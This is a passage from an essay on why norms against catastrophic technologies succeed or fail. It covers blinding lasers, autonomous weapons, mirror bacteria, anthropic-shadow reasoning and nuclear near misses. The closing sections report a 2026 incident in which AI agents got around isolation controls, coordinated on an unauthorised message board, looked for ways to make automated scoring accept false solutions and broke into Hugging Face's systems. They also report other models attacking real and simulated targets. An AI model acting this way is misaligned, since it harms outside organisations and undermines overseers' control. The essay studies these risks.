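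The United States at first opposed a ban but changed its policy in September 1995, and soon afterwards the Pentagon cancelled a rifle-mounted laser it had been developing. The country gave up little by agreeing, because the protocol bans only lasers specifically designed to cause permanent blindness. Armed forces kept the lasers they use to measure distance and guide bombs, even though these can blind people by accident. They also had a selfish reason to agree, which was to protect their own soldiers and pilots. Blinding lasers would have been small and fairly cheap, and other countries or terrorists could have used them.

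### Autonomous weapons

States have handled autonomous weapons very differently under the same convention. Once activated, these weapons select and attack targets without a person approving each strike. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition, began calling for a ban in 2013, and states have been discussing the subject under the convention since 2014.

In *How (Not) to Stop the Killer Robots* (2021), Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer argued that the coalition against autonomous weapons had modelled its strategy on the successful campaigns against blinding lasers, anti-personnel landmines and cluster munitions, and that this strategy was unlikely to work for autonomous weapons. A treaty can name landmines as the object it bans, but autonomy is a capability that many different weapons can have to varying degrees, from a small drone to a ship's missile defences. It is also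 harder to picture what is wrong with autonomy. In an earlier article, Rosert and Sauer criticised the coalition's reliance on the argument that machines cannot tell civilians from soldiers, since better machines might one day do so. They preferred the argument that letting a machine decide to kill someone violates human dignity, which would still apply to a perfectly accurate weapon. But to accept that argument, people have to object to the manner of a death rather than to an injury they can see.

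António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had wanted the talks to produce a binding agreement by the end of 2026. By August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate based on a draft text from the convention's expert group. According to a United Nations transcript, the group's chair later told a preparatory meeting that the experts had adopted their report by consensus on 4 September. They left open whether the eventual agreement would be binding. That same day, Le Poidevin (2026) reported in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* that the United States and Russia had proposed late changes and deletions. The United States wanted something closer to guidelines than a treaty, arguing that existing law already governs how armed forces fight. Russia, India and Turkey supported that position.

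Before the review conference in November, seven countries proposed opening treaty negotiations, but the conference did not agree to them. The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that the convention works by consensus, so any of its 128 member states can block a decision, and that activists accused Russia and the United States of doing so. The conference instead gave the expert group two more years to work out an agreement and recommend whether it should be binding. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) notes that the UN's disarmament chief called this a "significant achievement", while the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. In October, 163 states had backed a call in the UN General Assembly to negotiate an agreement. Most governments already support restraint, but the countries that lead in developing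 these weapons would have to give up the most and want a freer hand.

The consensus rule is not a convincing explanation, because the same convention produced the protocol on blinding lasers under the same rule (though with fewer members at the time). The lack of victims is not convincing either, because there may be victims by now. Four days before the conference, Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) quoted an Amnesty International official calling these weapons "no longer a hypothetical future threat". Activists say that armed forces have already used drones that can strike by themselves in some conflicts. But Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) points out that public information does not always establish how far a human was involved in a particular attack. Someone who survives a drone strike can describe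 the explosion but usually can't tell whether a person or a program chose the target, so the campaign may have victims who can't testify to what it wants to forbid.

### Mirror bacteria

The closest parallel to extinction-level AI risk is the risk from mirror bacteria. Many of the molecules of life exist in left-handed and right-handed forms that are mirror images of each other, and living things overwhelmingly use one form of each. Nearly all proteins, for example, consist of left-handed amino acids. A mirror bacterium would have every such molecule reversed. Nobody has made one, but in December 2024 an international group of scientists warned against doing so in *Science* and published an accompanying 299-page technical report.

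Scientists feared that a mirror bacterium might largely evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants, as well as the viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check. Most antibiotics would probably have little effect on it. If it escaped, it might cause lethal infections in a great many species. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* acknowledges that much of this is extrapolation and that scientists could not confirm some of it without creating the organism. As with AI and extinction, conclusive proof of the danger would come only from the catastrophe itself.

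Some of the scientists who gave the warning had been working towards mirror life and changed their minds. According to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*, they don't believe anyone is now trying to create mirror bacteria. The National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) summarises a workshop where American scientists discussed the subject. UNESCO's bioethics committee has recommended a worldwide precautionary moratorium. ECOticias, an environmental news site, reports that two philanthropic funders have said they will not pay for work aimed at creating mirror organisms. In March 2026 a scientific board that advises the UN secretary-general called the risks extraordinarily high.

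The United States went further in July 2026 by barring federal money for dangerous gain-of-function research, which covers experiments that make biological agents more harmful. The policy, published by the health department's office for emergency preparedness (ASPR, 2026), specifies that this includes creating mirror organisms. It does not ban privately funded work, as the research-training organisation CITI Program points out, and no binding worldwide prohibition exists.

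This is remarkable progress against a danger that has no victims and may never have any. But restraint has required little sacrifice so far. In 2024 the scientists thought a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away, so for now hardly anyone has to stop doing anything. A mirror bacterium would also have little use beyond the scientific achievement of making it. Mirror molecules, however, are very useful, because the body is slow to break them down. More than 20 approved medicines contain at least one right-handed amino acid. The techniques for making mirror molecules also lead toward a mirror bacterium, so scientists disagree about how early in that research to stop.

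Restraint will become harder if the technology gets closer. In 2026, researchers at the University of Minnesota reported using non-living chemicals to build a synthetic cell that could copy its genome and divide for a few generations. Similar methods might one day help someone build a mirror bacterium, although this was not a mirror cell and the researchers did not claim it was fully alive. Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, recommends an international code of conduct and voluntary commitments from scientists and funders as a step towards regulation. RAND's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* argues that lasting prevention requires the United States to work with rival scientific powers, especially China, because an effort limited to allies could provoke the competition it was meant to avoid.

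### What separates the successes from the failures

The table sets out what each attempt asked for, including the two nuclear cases, which did have victims.

| Attempt | Who had to give something up | What it was worth to them | How definite the forbidden act was | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan | The United States and any country that wanted a bomb | The most powerful weapon in the world | Fairly definite, but hard to check without intrusive inspection | Failed within a year |
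| Non-use of nuclear weapons | Nuclear-armed states | Usually little, since they kept the weapons | Very definite | No use in war since 1945 |
| Recombinant DNA pause | A few hundred biologists | Some months' delay | Definite: two classes of experiment | Held until guidelines replaced it |
| Blinding lasers | Armed forces with laser programmes | Little, since they kept their other lasers | Definite: lasers designed to blind permanently | Binding ban |
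| Autonomous weapons | Leading military powers | A great deal, and probably more each year | Vague: a function that many weapons can have | Two more years of talks |
| Mirror bacteria | A few biologists and funders | Very little for the organism, more for the research leading to it | Definite for the organism, disputed for the steps before it | Funding restrictions, no binding ban |

The absence of victims cannot explain why some of these attempts did better than others, because the four that began without victims range from a binding ban to more than a decade of talks. How much powerful people had to give up explains the differences better, since the norms that succeeded required little of them. It also explains the nuclear cases, in which the same two bombings preceded both a failed plan and a norm that has lasted. Similarly, according to a work that Hatz reviews, the 1968 treaty against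 the spread of nuclear weapons became possible only once the superpowers could destroy each other and both wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb. Those were changes in the superpowers' interests rather than in what they knew about Hiroshima.

How clearly the forbidden act was defined also seems to matter, but this is difficult to separate from how much governments stood to lose. A government that expects to lose a lot from a rule has a reason to argue over definitions, so vagueness may partly result from opposition. What a government stands to lose can also change. The United States thought blinding lasers were worth keeping until 1995, then decided they weren't, partly because campaigners had changed how people would see such weapons. Six well-known cases are also far too few to settle the matter, particularly since people tend to remember the attempts that succeeded.

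The premise that strong norms need witnesses or an aftermath is therefore false if it covers every norm, since the blinding laser protocol is binding international law that came before the harm. But a narrower version still stands. People have banned things without victims when they had little to lose, but none of these four cases shows a powerful government or industry giving up something it greatly valued. Victims might make that more likely by making it politically harder to refuse, and later treaties that followed disasters offer some support for this. The Baruch Plan suggests that even victims may not be enough when governments would have to give up a great deal.

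Earlier suffering also helped in the successful cases. Nobody had experienced a war with blinding lasers, but people knew blindness, and the biologists of 1974 knew what epidemics do. Perhaps a norm can form without victims of the forbidden act as long as people are familiar with the injury. Even then, a norm against risking human extinction would be harder to establish, because people have no experience of extinction.

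### How advanced AI compares

Advanced AI is much closer to autonomous weapons than to mirror bacteria in how much people would give up by forgoing it. Zaidi and Dafoe give several reasons it would be harder to control than nuclear technology was in the 1940s. Private companies do most of the development, and AI is already valuable across the economy, whereas the economic value of nuclear energy was unclear in the late 1940s. They also see no obvious point at which more capable AI would stop being an advantage, whereas more bombs add little to a country's security once it can be sure of striking back after a nuclear attack. Under a prohibition, companies, governments and customers would therefore have to give up something they want, and keep doing so as it became more valuable.

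The forbidden act is also hard to define. A rule against building AI that could end humanity is easy to state, but nobody can inspect a system and tell whether it breaks the rule. Developers reach greater capability gradually, as biologists might approach a mirror bacterium, and the useful and dangerous steps may be the same. Mirror biology at least has a recognisable end point, a living cell made of reversed molecules. Zaidi and Dafoe add that rival powers can verify nuclear tests and missile deployments more easily than they can verify AI development.

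The causal chain from AI to harm is also longer. Someone who heard that a bomb had destroyed Hiroshima could immediately understand what had happened, while Zaidi and Dafoe describe accident risks from AI as more subtle, dependent on theory or "fantastic seeming". Misuse is more familiar but involves more people. Gibbons (2026) observes in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that the head of an AI company does not launch a weapon. The harm comes later, when other people use a released system maliciously, and the company can blame them.

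Encouragingly, some of the people who understand advanced AI best are among those warning about it, as was the case with recombinant DNA and mirror life. In both biological cases, the scientists who raised the alarm could also stop much of the dangerous work by not doing it themselves. But if an AI researcher stops, colleagues and competitors may carry on, and the researcher's employer could lose far more than a delayed experiment.

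The protocol on blinding lasers suggests a more limited approach, since it banned one use of a technology and left armed forces nearly every other use they wanted. Governments could likewise forbid particular acts, such as deliberately releasing an AI system that copies itself between computers and resists being shut down. Few companies would lose much by agreeing, and the act is fairly well defined. But such a rule would not cover a system that its developers believed to be safe, or a gradual handover of power that nobody intended, so it would not address some of the main ways AI could cause extinction.

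## What a history without catastrophe can show

Humanity's survival so far, including through several years of increasingly capable AI, is weak evidence that the risk of extinction is low. Anyone who looks back will find that humanity survived, whether the risk was high or low. A clean record is usually good evidence of safety because people are still there to record the failures. For example, an airline that has flown for fifty years without a crash is probably safer than one that crashes every year. People who want a norm against extinction-level AI still have no victims to point to, and a sceptic can use this against them.

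Only some histories leave anyone to observe them, and the resulting bias in evidence is called an observation selection effect. Researchers disagree about how much it should change estimates of risk, and some think it should not change them at all.

### The anthropic shadow

*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) presents a simple model of the bias, using a single catastrophe that may have struck in the past, such as an enormous volcanic eruption. P is the probability that it struck, without taking into account that observers exist today. Q is the probability that observers would exist today if it had struck. For a disaster in the distant past, Q covers immediate survival and also, according to *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (Ćirković, 2007), whether evolution could still have led to humans afterwards.

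Suppose that P and Q are both 0.1, and imagine 1,000 planets like Earth. The catastrophe strikes 100 of them, and only 10 of those have observers today. It misses the other 900, all of which have observers in this model. That makes 910 planets with observers, and on 10 of them, about 1.1 per cent, the observers have the catastrophe in their past. The general formula does the same calculation:

Chance that it struck, given that observers exist = PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

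The numerator, PQ, is the chance that the catastrophe struck and still left observers. The denominator adds 1 − P, the chance that it never struck, to cover every way observers could exist. With these numbers the result is 0.01 divided by 0.91, or about 0.011. The catastrophe had a 10 per cent chance of striking, so on this reading the observers' history makes such events look about nine times rarer than they are.

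The distortion grows as Q falls. It disappears when Q is 1, because everyone who could observe the catastrophe survives it. When Q is 0, no observer can find such an event in the past, and Ćirković and colleagues conclude that history then gives no reliable estimate of its probability. They use the term "anthropic shadow" for the region of events that observers cannot find. For example, no one could discover that an asteroid 100 kilometres wide hit Earth within the last million years, because the impact would have left nobody to look for the crater.

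Evidence from beyond Earth can avoid this problem. Astronomers can count the asteroids now near Earth, or watch stars explode in other galaxies, and those counts do not depend on Earth having escaped disaster. In a well-known 1983 argument, the physicists Piet Hut and Martin Rees argued that particle colliders would not destroy the world, because cosmic rays had been causing more energetic collisions for about 4.5 billion years and Earth and the Moon were still here. Ćirković and colleagues thought that Earth's survival offered no reassurance, because one of the feared accidents, a collapse of empty space into a different physical state, would have left nobody to notice it.

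### Why survival may still count as evidence

The philosopher Teruji Thomas argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024) that this is a mistake. The calculation with 1,000 planets shows what observers should expect to find if they already know P, but people who study the past are trying to find out what P is. Thomas argues that these questions have different answers. Someone who knows that a catastrophe has a 10 per cent chance of striking in each period, and that life has a 10 per cent chance of surviving it, should expect to find catastrophes in only 1.1 per cent of past periods. But someone who doesn't know the chance of a catastrophe, and finds catastrophes in 1.1 per cent of a very long series of periods, should estimate that chance at about 1.1 per cent, without multiplying by nine.

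This is because two effects cancel out. Given that life survived, a small number of past catastrophes suggests that the true rate is higher than the observed rate. But long survival is evidence that the rate is low, because frequent catastrophes would probably have ended life earlier. Thomas compares ignoring the second effect to judging a patient's test result without considering how common the disease is.

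Let p be the unknown chance of a catastrophe in each period and q the chance of surviving one. The probability of getting k catastrophes in n periods and surviving them all is the number of possible orders multiplied by pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏqᵏ. Without qᵏ, this is the formula for getting k heads in n tosses of a biased coin. The factor qᵏ depends on how deadly catastrophes are and how many there were, but it is the same for every value of p, so it does not make any value of p more believable than another. The formula that Ćirković and colleagues give for a series of disasters contains the same factor.

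Survival is also evidence about the risk when every catastrophe would be fatal. Suppose someone initially thinks the chance of catastrophe per period is equally likely to be 1 in 10 or 1 in 1,000. Life would survive 50 periods about 0.5 per cent of the time at the higher rate and about 95 per cent of the time at the lower one, so anyone alive after 50 periods has evidence favouring the lower rate by about 185 to 1.

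Thomas argues that people can learn about the risk of a catastrophe from having survived, even though survivors could not have observed anything else. In Thomas's example, Jack lives on Earth and Jill lives on Mars, and volcanic eruptions can wipe out life on Earth but cannot affect Mars. Jill has studied Earth's history and could have discovered that everyone there had died, so hardly anyone would deny that she can learn something about eruptions from Earth's long survival. Jack knows the same history. The only relevant difference is that he knows he is Jack and she knows she is Jill, and Thomas cannot see how that could bear on the rate of eruptions, so if Jill should conclude that the rate is low, Jack should too.

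### What remains disputed

Thomas admits that one step is controversial. People normally match their confidence to known chances, so they are 50 per cent confident that a fair coin will land heads. *Doomsday and objective chance* (2021) defended a version of this principle for cases where the evidence includes someone's own existence or place in the world. The principle is harder to apply when the outcome affects how many people will ever live. Some philosophers think that a person should reason as if they had been picked at random from everyone who will ever live. Being the hundred-billionth human is then more likely if there will be 200 billion humans than if there will be 200 trillion. This is the basis of the doomsday argument, which concludes that humanity will probably end sooner than other evidence suggests. Thomas thinks that people should be able to reason about coins and volcanoes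 without first solving such puzzles.

The puzzles are far from solved. *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (2026) discusses whether the total number of people, N, should enter the calculation as a factor of 1/N, a factor that favours a short future. Neal argued in 2006 that it should not, and that people learn only that N is at least as large as their own place in the order of births. Those who accept the factor must still decide whom to count. If they count all mammals or all animals, they come much later in the order, and the predicted future of that group is longer.

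One can defend the anthropic shadow with a similar choice. If there are a great many inhabited planets, observers will exist on some of them even if catastrophes are common. Someone who compares themselves only with observers at the same stage of their own planet's history can then treat their existence as guaranteed, and the correction works as in the example with 1,000 planets. But it's hard to say what "the same stage" would mean for an alien species, or why a person should leave out everyone who lived earlier or later.

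Turchin (2022), in *A Pin and a Balloon*, accepts the anthropic shadow and estimates that it usually shortens the time Earth is likely to stay habitable by a factor of 10 to 100, which still leaves at least millions of years. He worries more that a sterilising catastrophe might be long overdue, so that a small human action could trigger it. Burock (2025), in *The Anthropocentric Bias of Anthropic Reasoning*, takes nearly the opposite view, arguing that selection raises the same statistical problem for any set of things and that treating observers as special only obscures it.

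Thomas seems to be right about the simple model, since the survival factor does drop out for anyone who counts their existence as evidence. Whether they should count it is disputed, but the answer may not matter much in practice. In *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) tried to estimate the rate of cosmic catastrophes while avoiding the bias. If such events were frequent, most observers would live on planets that formed early, but Earth formed rather late. By Thomas's account, they concluded with 95 per cent confidence that such events come on average at least 2.5 billion years apart. Thomas calculates that counting survival as evidence gives 4.5 billion years, so the two methods differ by less than a factor of two.

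### How low the natural risk must be

Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, used the age of the human species to put an upper limit on the extinction risk from all natural causes, including causes nobody has thought of. Fossils show that *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the yearly risk μ is constant, the chance of surviving t years is e^(−μt). At a yearly risk of 1 in 14,000, the chance of lasting 200,000 years is about one in a million, so the true risk is almost certainly lower. At 1 in 87,000, the chance is about one in ten, which gives a tighter limit with less confidence. If the count starts with the genus *Homo*, about two million years ago, the second limit tightens to 1 in 870,000. The actual risk could be far below these limits.

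They then tested whether selection could have misled them. A species needs time to develop language and science before it can study its own past, so perhaps only species lucky enough to survive that long ever do. They modelled this development in four ways: as a single chance step, as a step that becomes likelier over time, as a series of steps, and as a fixed wait.

With a single chance step, selection raises the limits by less than a factor of two, however slow the step usually is. If the extinction risk were very high, the few species that managed to study their past would nearly all have developed unusually fast and have only a short history behind them. For example, if the risk were 1 in 1,000 a year and the step normally took a million years, the species that completed the step before going extinct would typically do so after only about 1,000 years. Human history is far longer than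 that. Models with a chance that rises over time, or with a series of steps, give similar results unless they make early development almost impossible.

An exception would arise if every species needed exactly 200,000 years to start studying its past. All that succeeded would then find at least 200,000 years of survival, and they could learn nothing about the risk from it. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider such a fixed wait implausible. Some people in Africa were making art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia. Given this variation, it seems very likely that science could have arrived much earlier.

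The limits on natural extinction risk can also be checked against evidence that depends less on human survival. Typical extinction rates for other mammals are well below the 1 in 14,000 ceiling, and the fossil record contains only 18 mass extinctions in 541 million years. Archaeological evidence shows communities in South Africa thriving before and after the eruption of Toba in Indonesia about 74,000 years ago, which Ćirković and colleagues thought might have reduced humanity to about 1,000 people. Most other great apes also show no sign of a population collapse at that time. If humans had survived only by extraordinary luck, other species should probably have suffered too.

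Thomas thinks even this modest correction for selection is unnecessary. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues take it as given that humans survived long enough to become observers, but that survival is itself evidence of low risk, and counting it brings back the original limits. With or without the correction, natural causes pose little danger in any one year.

These limits apply only to risks that have stayed the same or fallen, so they offer no reassurance about new technologies. For nearly all of those 200,000 years there were no nuclear weapons or AI systems, so humanity's survival is little evidence about the risk from either. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues show how easily a man-made risk could exceed the limits. John F. Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis at between one in three and even. At those odds, if one nuclear war in a thousand led to extinction, the risk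 in 1962 would have been more than four times their highest limit. They advise caution before dismissing risks from future technologies, and give artificial general intelligence (AI about as broadly capable as a person) as one example.

### What this means for AI

The record of advanced AI is only a few years long, so it is weak evidence of safety even if Thomas is right. Suppose AI carried a 10 per cent risk of extinction every year. Humanity would still have about a 59 per cent chance of surviving five years, so survival would be less than twice as likely if there were no risk at all. On the anthropic shadow view, five safe years do not favour no risk over a 10 per cent yearly risk at all, because anyone able to check was bound to find that humanity had survived. The two sides reach nearly the same practical conclusion, though they disagree about how to reason.

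Even that calculation is generous, because it assumes the risk stays the same from year to year. AI systems keep changing, and safe years with systems too weak to cause extinction are not evidence that stronger ones are safe. AI also lacks the kind of natural evidence available for particle colliders, where cosmic rays had already produced similar collisions without destroying Earth.

The selection effect applies less to irreversible loss of control than to extinction. People under permanent AI control would still be observers, so the fact that humans still seem to be in charge is ordinary evidence about this risk. But that evidence covers only a few years, and people might not notice a slow loss of influence.

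Smaller failures are more informative. When an AI system deceives its users, breaks out of a test environment or causes an accident that kills a few people, nearly everyone survives to record it. In the anthropic shadow model, the probability of survival, Q, is then close to 1, and the bias almost disappears. Companies may still hide such failures or fail to notice them, but investigators and reporting rules can help uncover them. These failures can also happen often enough for people to compare different kinds of systems and see whether a precaution works.

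Estimating the probability of extinction from a count of smaller failures is much harder. Sienicki and Sienicki divide the probability of an existential outcome into two parts. The first is the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe multiplied by the chance that it leads to such an outcome. The second is the chance of reaching that outcome without any such catastrophe. They give no calibrated estimates of these probabilities. Smaller failures, including near misses, may help people estimate how likely a catastrophe is, but they provide much less evidence about whether people could recover from one. They may provide almost no evidence about a gradual loss of control in which no single failure looks serious.

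## Near misses as evidence and as a spur to action

A near miss is an event that could have led to disaster but did not, because of luck or a safeguard that held. Near misses appeal to people who want a norm against extinction-level AI, because they reveal a danger while everyone is still alive to respond. But people can draw opposite lessons from the same event.

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov was on duty outside Moscow when an early warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. The alert carried the system's highest confidence level, as Nazir and Imtiaz recount in *The Algorithm and the Bomb*, and protocol required Petrov to report it up the chain of command immediately. He correctly judged it a false alarm. The satellites had registered sunlight on high clouds as missile launches.

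One reading is that nuclear war almost began, because a more obedient officer might have passed the warning to leaders who had only minutes to decide. Another is that the safeguards held, because the Soviet Union had placed people between its satellites and its missiles to catch such mistakes. Nobody can know what would have happened with a different officer on duty, so the facts do not settle which reading is better.

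### Estimating risk from near misses

Suppose historians find 13 near misses in 50 years, each of which might have started a nuclear war but didn't. They can estimate the yearly risk of war by multiplying the number of near misses per year by the chance that one escalates. The first number is 13 divided by 50, or 0.26. The chance of escalation is harder to estimate because none of the 13 escalated.

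A simple approach is to start from a uniform prior, which means treating every possible chance of escalation, from 0 to 100 per cent, as equally likely before looking at the record. After n near misses and no war, this gives:

Estimated chance that a near miss escalates = 1 / (n + 2)

The formula adds two imaginary near misses to the historians' data, one that escalated and one that did not. With the 13 real ones, none of which escalated, this gives a 1/15 chance, or about 6.7 per cent, that a near miss escalates. Multiplying by 0.26 near misses a year gives a risk of about 1.7 per cent a year. At that rate, a war within the next 50 years would be more likely than not.

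The table shows what happens if the historians find fewer or more near misses in the same 50 years.

| Near misses in 50 years, with no war | Near misses per year | Estimated chance that one escalates | Estimated risk of war per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 33% | 0.7% |
| 5 | 0.10 | 14% | 1.4% |
| 13 | 0.26 | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| 26 | 0.52 | 3.6% | 1.9% |
| 100 | 2.00 | 1.0% | 2.0% |

Learning of a fourteenth near miss in the same 50 years barely changes the estimated yearly risk of war, which rises from 1.73 to 1.75 per cent. The extra case raises the estimated frequency of near misses to 0.28 a year but lowers the estimated chance that one escalates to 1/16. Someone who feels that war is closer than they thought may be responding to the first change, and someone who feels reassured that the system works may be responding to the second. However many near misses are added, the estimate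 stays below 2 per cent, or one in 50, because those 50 years passed without a war.

The starting assumption matters much more. If the historians had good reason to begin by thinking that only about one near miss in 100 escalates, and held that view as firmly as if they had already seen 100 cases, their estimate after 13 more would be 1/113, and the yearly risk would be about 0.2 per cent. *We're all going to die?*, an essay on AI and international relations theory, objects to treating the odds of an existential threat like lottery odds, because there are no past cases from which to calculate them. Near misses only partly answer this objection, because they show how often danger arises, but estimates of the chance that one escalates still depend mostly on judgement.

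The calculation also treats all near misses as alike, although some come much closer to disaster than others. In January 1961 an American bomber broke up over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs. A government engineer later concluded that a single switch had prevented one of them from exploding. Knowing this gives someone a better reason to worry than knowing only that another incident occurred, so investigating how each near miss ended is usually more informative than counting them.

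### When near misses make people bolder

In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley studied how people respond to lucky escapes. In one experiment, participants evaluated the manager of an unmanned spacecraft project. Everyone read about the same decisions, but the mission succeeded in one version, failed in another, and escaped failure only by luck in a third. Participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and well above the one whose mission failed.

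In another experiment, participants operated a simulated Mars rover and chose whether to drive when a dust storm might damage it. All knew the odds of damage, but some also learned that the rover had come through earlier storms unharmed. These participants were more willing to drive, and the same odds seemed less dangerous to them.

In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (2012), Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin looked for conditions that would reverse this effect. They asked people to make decisions about a hurricane approaching their home, a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season, and deep-water oil drilling. People who saw an earlier near miss as a disaster that had not occurred underestimated the danger and took fewer precautions. When the description helped people see it as a disaster that had almost happened, the effect disappeared and they became more willing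 to protect themselves. The pattern held for people with different amounts of experience with the hazards.

This suggests that publicising an AI near miss could make people less careful if the account dwells on how well things turned out. But the experiments involved familiar dangers. People know what a hurricane does to a house, so a brief description is enough to convey what nearly happened. After an AI incident, people may disagree about whether there was any disaster to avoid.

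Participants in the rover study knew the odds, so an earlier escape gave them no good reason to change their minds. But nobody knows the odds that an AI incident will escalate, so an escape is some evidence that they are lower than previously thought, as the calculation about nuclear war shows. A person who becomes slightly less worried after a harmless incident may be reasoning correctly. It is a mistake, however, to treat one escape as strong evidence or to ignore how close it was.

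### The Cuban missile crisis and the alarm of 1983

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 was a near miss that the world watched. President Kennedy announced on television that the Soviet Union was putting nuclear missiles in Cuba, and for six days people knew war might start at any moment. The following June, Washington and Moscow agreed to set up a hotline so their leaders could communicate quickly in a crisis. In August they signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and underwater.

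The crisis probably helped to bring about both agreements, but it was not the only cause. Fallout from tests had already caused widespread protest, and negotiators had been discussing a test ban since 1958, so leaders badly frightened by the crisis had a proposal ready to use.

Even then, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to only a partial test ban. According to *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), in early 1963 their difference over a comprehensive ban came down to the number of inspections allowed each year on Soviet territory. The Americans wanted seven, and the Soviets would allow three. They never closed the gap, and the treaty they signed left both countries free to test underground. Each went on enlarging its arsenal. A terrifying public near miss thus led to valuable agreements that required both governments to give up fairly little.

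People in 1962 also did not know how dangerous the crisis had been. A September 2026 article in Foreign Affairs, retold in Russian by the Azerbaijani news site Minval, describes several episodes that could have led to nuclear use. American officials planned an invasion of Cuba without knowing the full extent of the Soviet nuclear presence there. A Soviet submarine came close to firing a nuclear torpedo at American ships. An American spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace, and nuclear-armed fighters went to escort it home. The submarine episode became widely known only four decades later, so it cannot have contributed to the public alarm that preceded the hotline.

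Petrov's false alarm remained secret until the 1990s. The Soviet military could still learn from it and correct the warning system, but the public could not demand anything in response to an event it had never heard of. The American government also could not know that a Soviet satellite fault had put both countries at risk. Secrecy therefore prevented the shared public knowledge that a norm needs.

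The two cases differ in more than publicity. Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, lived through nearly two weeks of crisis, whereas Petrov's alarm was over within minutes and no head of government had to make a decision. The comparison therefore doesn't prove that publicity caused the agreements of 1963, though it does show that a near miss, however close to disaster, can do little to spur the public to act if it is kept secret.

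Companies can keep near misses to themselves too, as US airlines once did. In 1974 a United Airlines crew approaching Dulles airport near Washington misunderstood an instruction, descended too early and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned only its own pilots. Six weeks later a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The industry had no system for sharing near misses until 1976, when NASA began collecting reports confidentially from across aviation.

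### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task with little human direction. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its role on 21 July. It had been testing several models' hacking skills with some of their usual safeguards reduced. According to its later statement, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got around controls meant to keep them off the internet, compromised parts of OpenAI's own research systems and then broke into Hugging Face's.

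OpenAI invited researchers from two non-profits, METR and Redwood Research, to study the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how agents that were supposed to work in isolation coordinated the attack over several days on an unauthorised message board. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and some 700 took part in the attack, according to Mint's *AI agents going 'rogue' should prompt the world to think*.

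The agents were trying to do well on a test, and do not seem to have been trying to escape human control for its own sake. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously. Early reports suggested that the agents were looking for the test's answers, but METR later concluded that they were mainly trying to find out how the automated scoring worked. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) adds that some of the test problems were impossible, and that the agents looked for ways to get the scoring system to accept false solutions. Some agents gave up their own chance of success to help the group.

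OpenAI had several chances to stop this earlier. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that the behaviour emerged more than two months before the intrusion. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company overlooked or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and leaving their test environments. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), OpenAI found out that its own agents were behind the attack when it asked Hugging Face to cancel the login credentials they had used and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

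On 30 July Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured security tests dating back to April. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that one model's malicious software ran on 15 systems. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that OpenAI said incidents involving the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, and the company Irregular were separate from the Hugging Face intrusion.

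In September the institute reported on simulated tests of GPT-6 Astra, a newer OpenAI model, with its protections against hacking switched off. The model attacked targets outside its task without being asked in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). The attacks harmed no real systems, but they suggest that the behaviour seen in July was not a one-off and may become more common in more capable models.

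### A near miss for loss of control, or a security failure

In ordinary computer security terms, the Hugging Face intrusion was an actual breach rather than a near miss, because the agents got in. Informed people disagree about whether it was a near miss for irreversible loss of control.

Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, wrote that compared with the incidents of six months earlier, this one felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", according to Mother Jones. She was not sure that people would get another warning before it was too late. In *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, the blogger thezvi (2026) wrote that the events closely matched what people worried about AI had predicted, and that readers would have dismissed the same story as too obvious if it were fiction.

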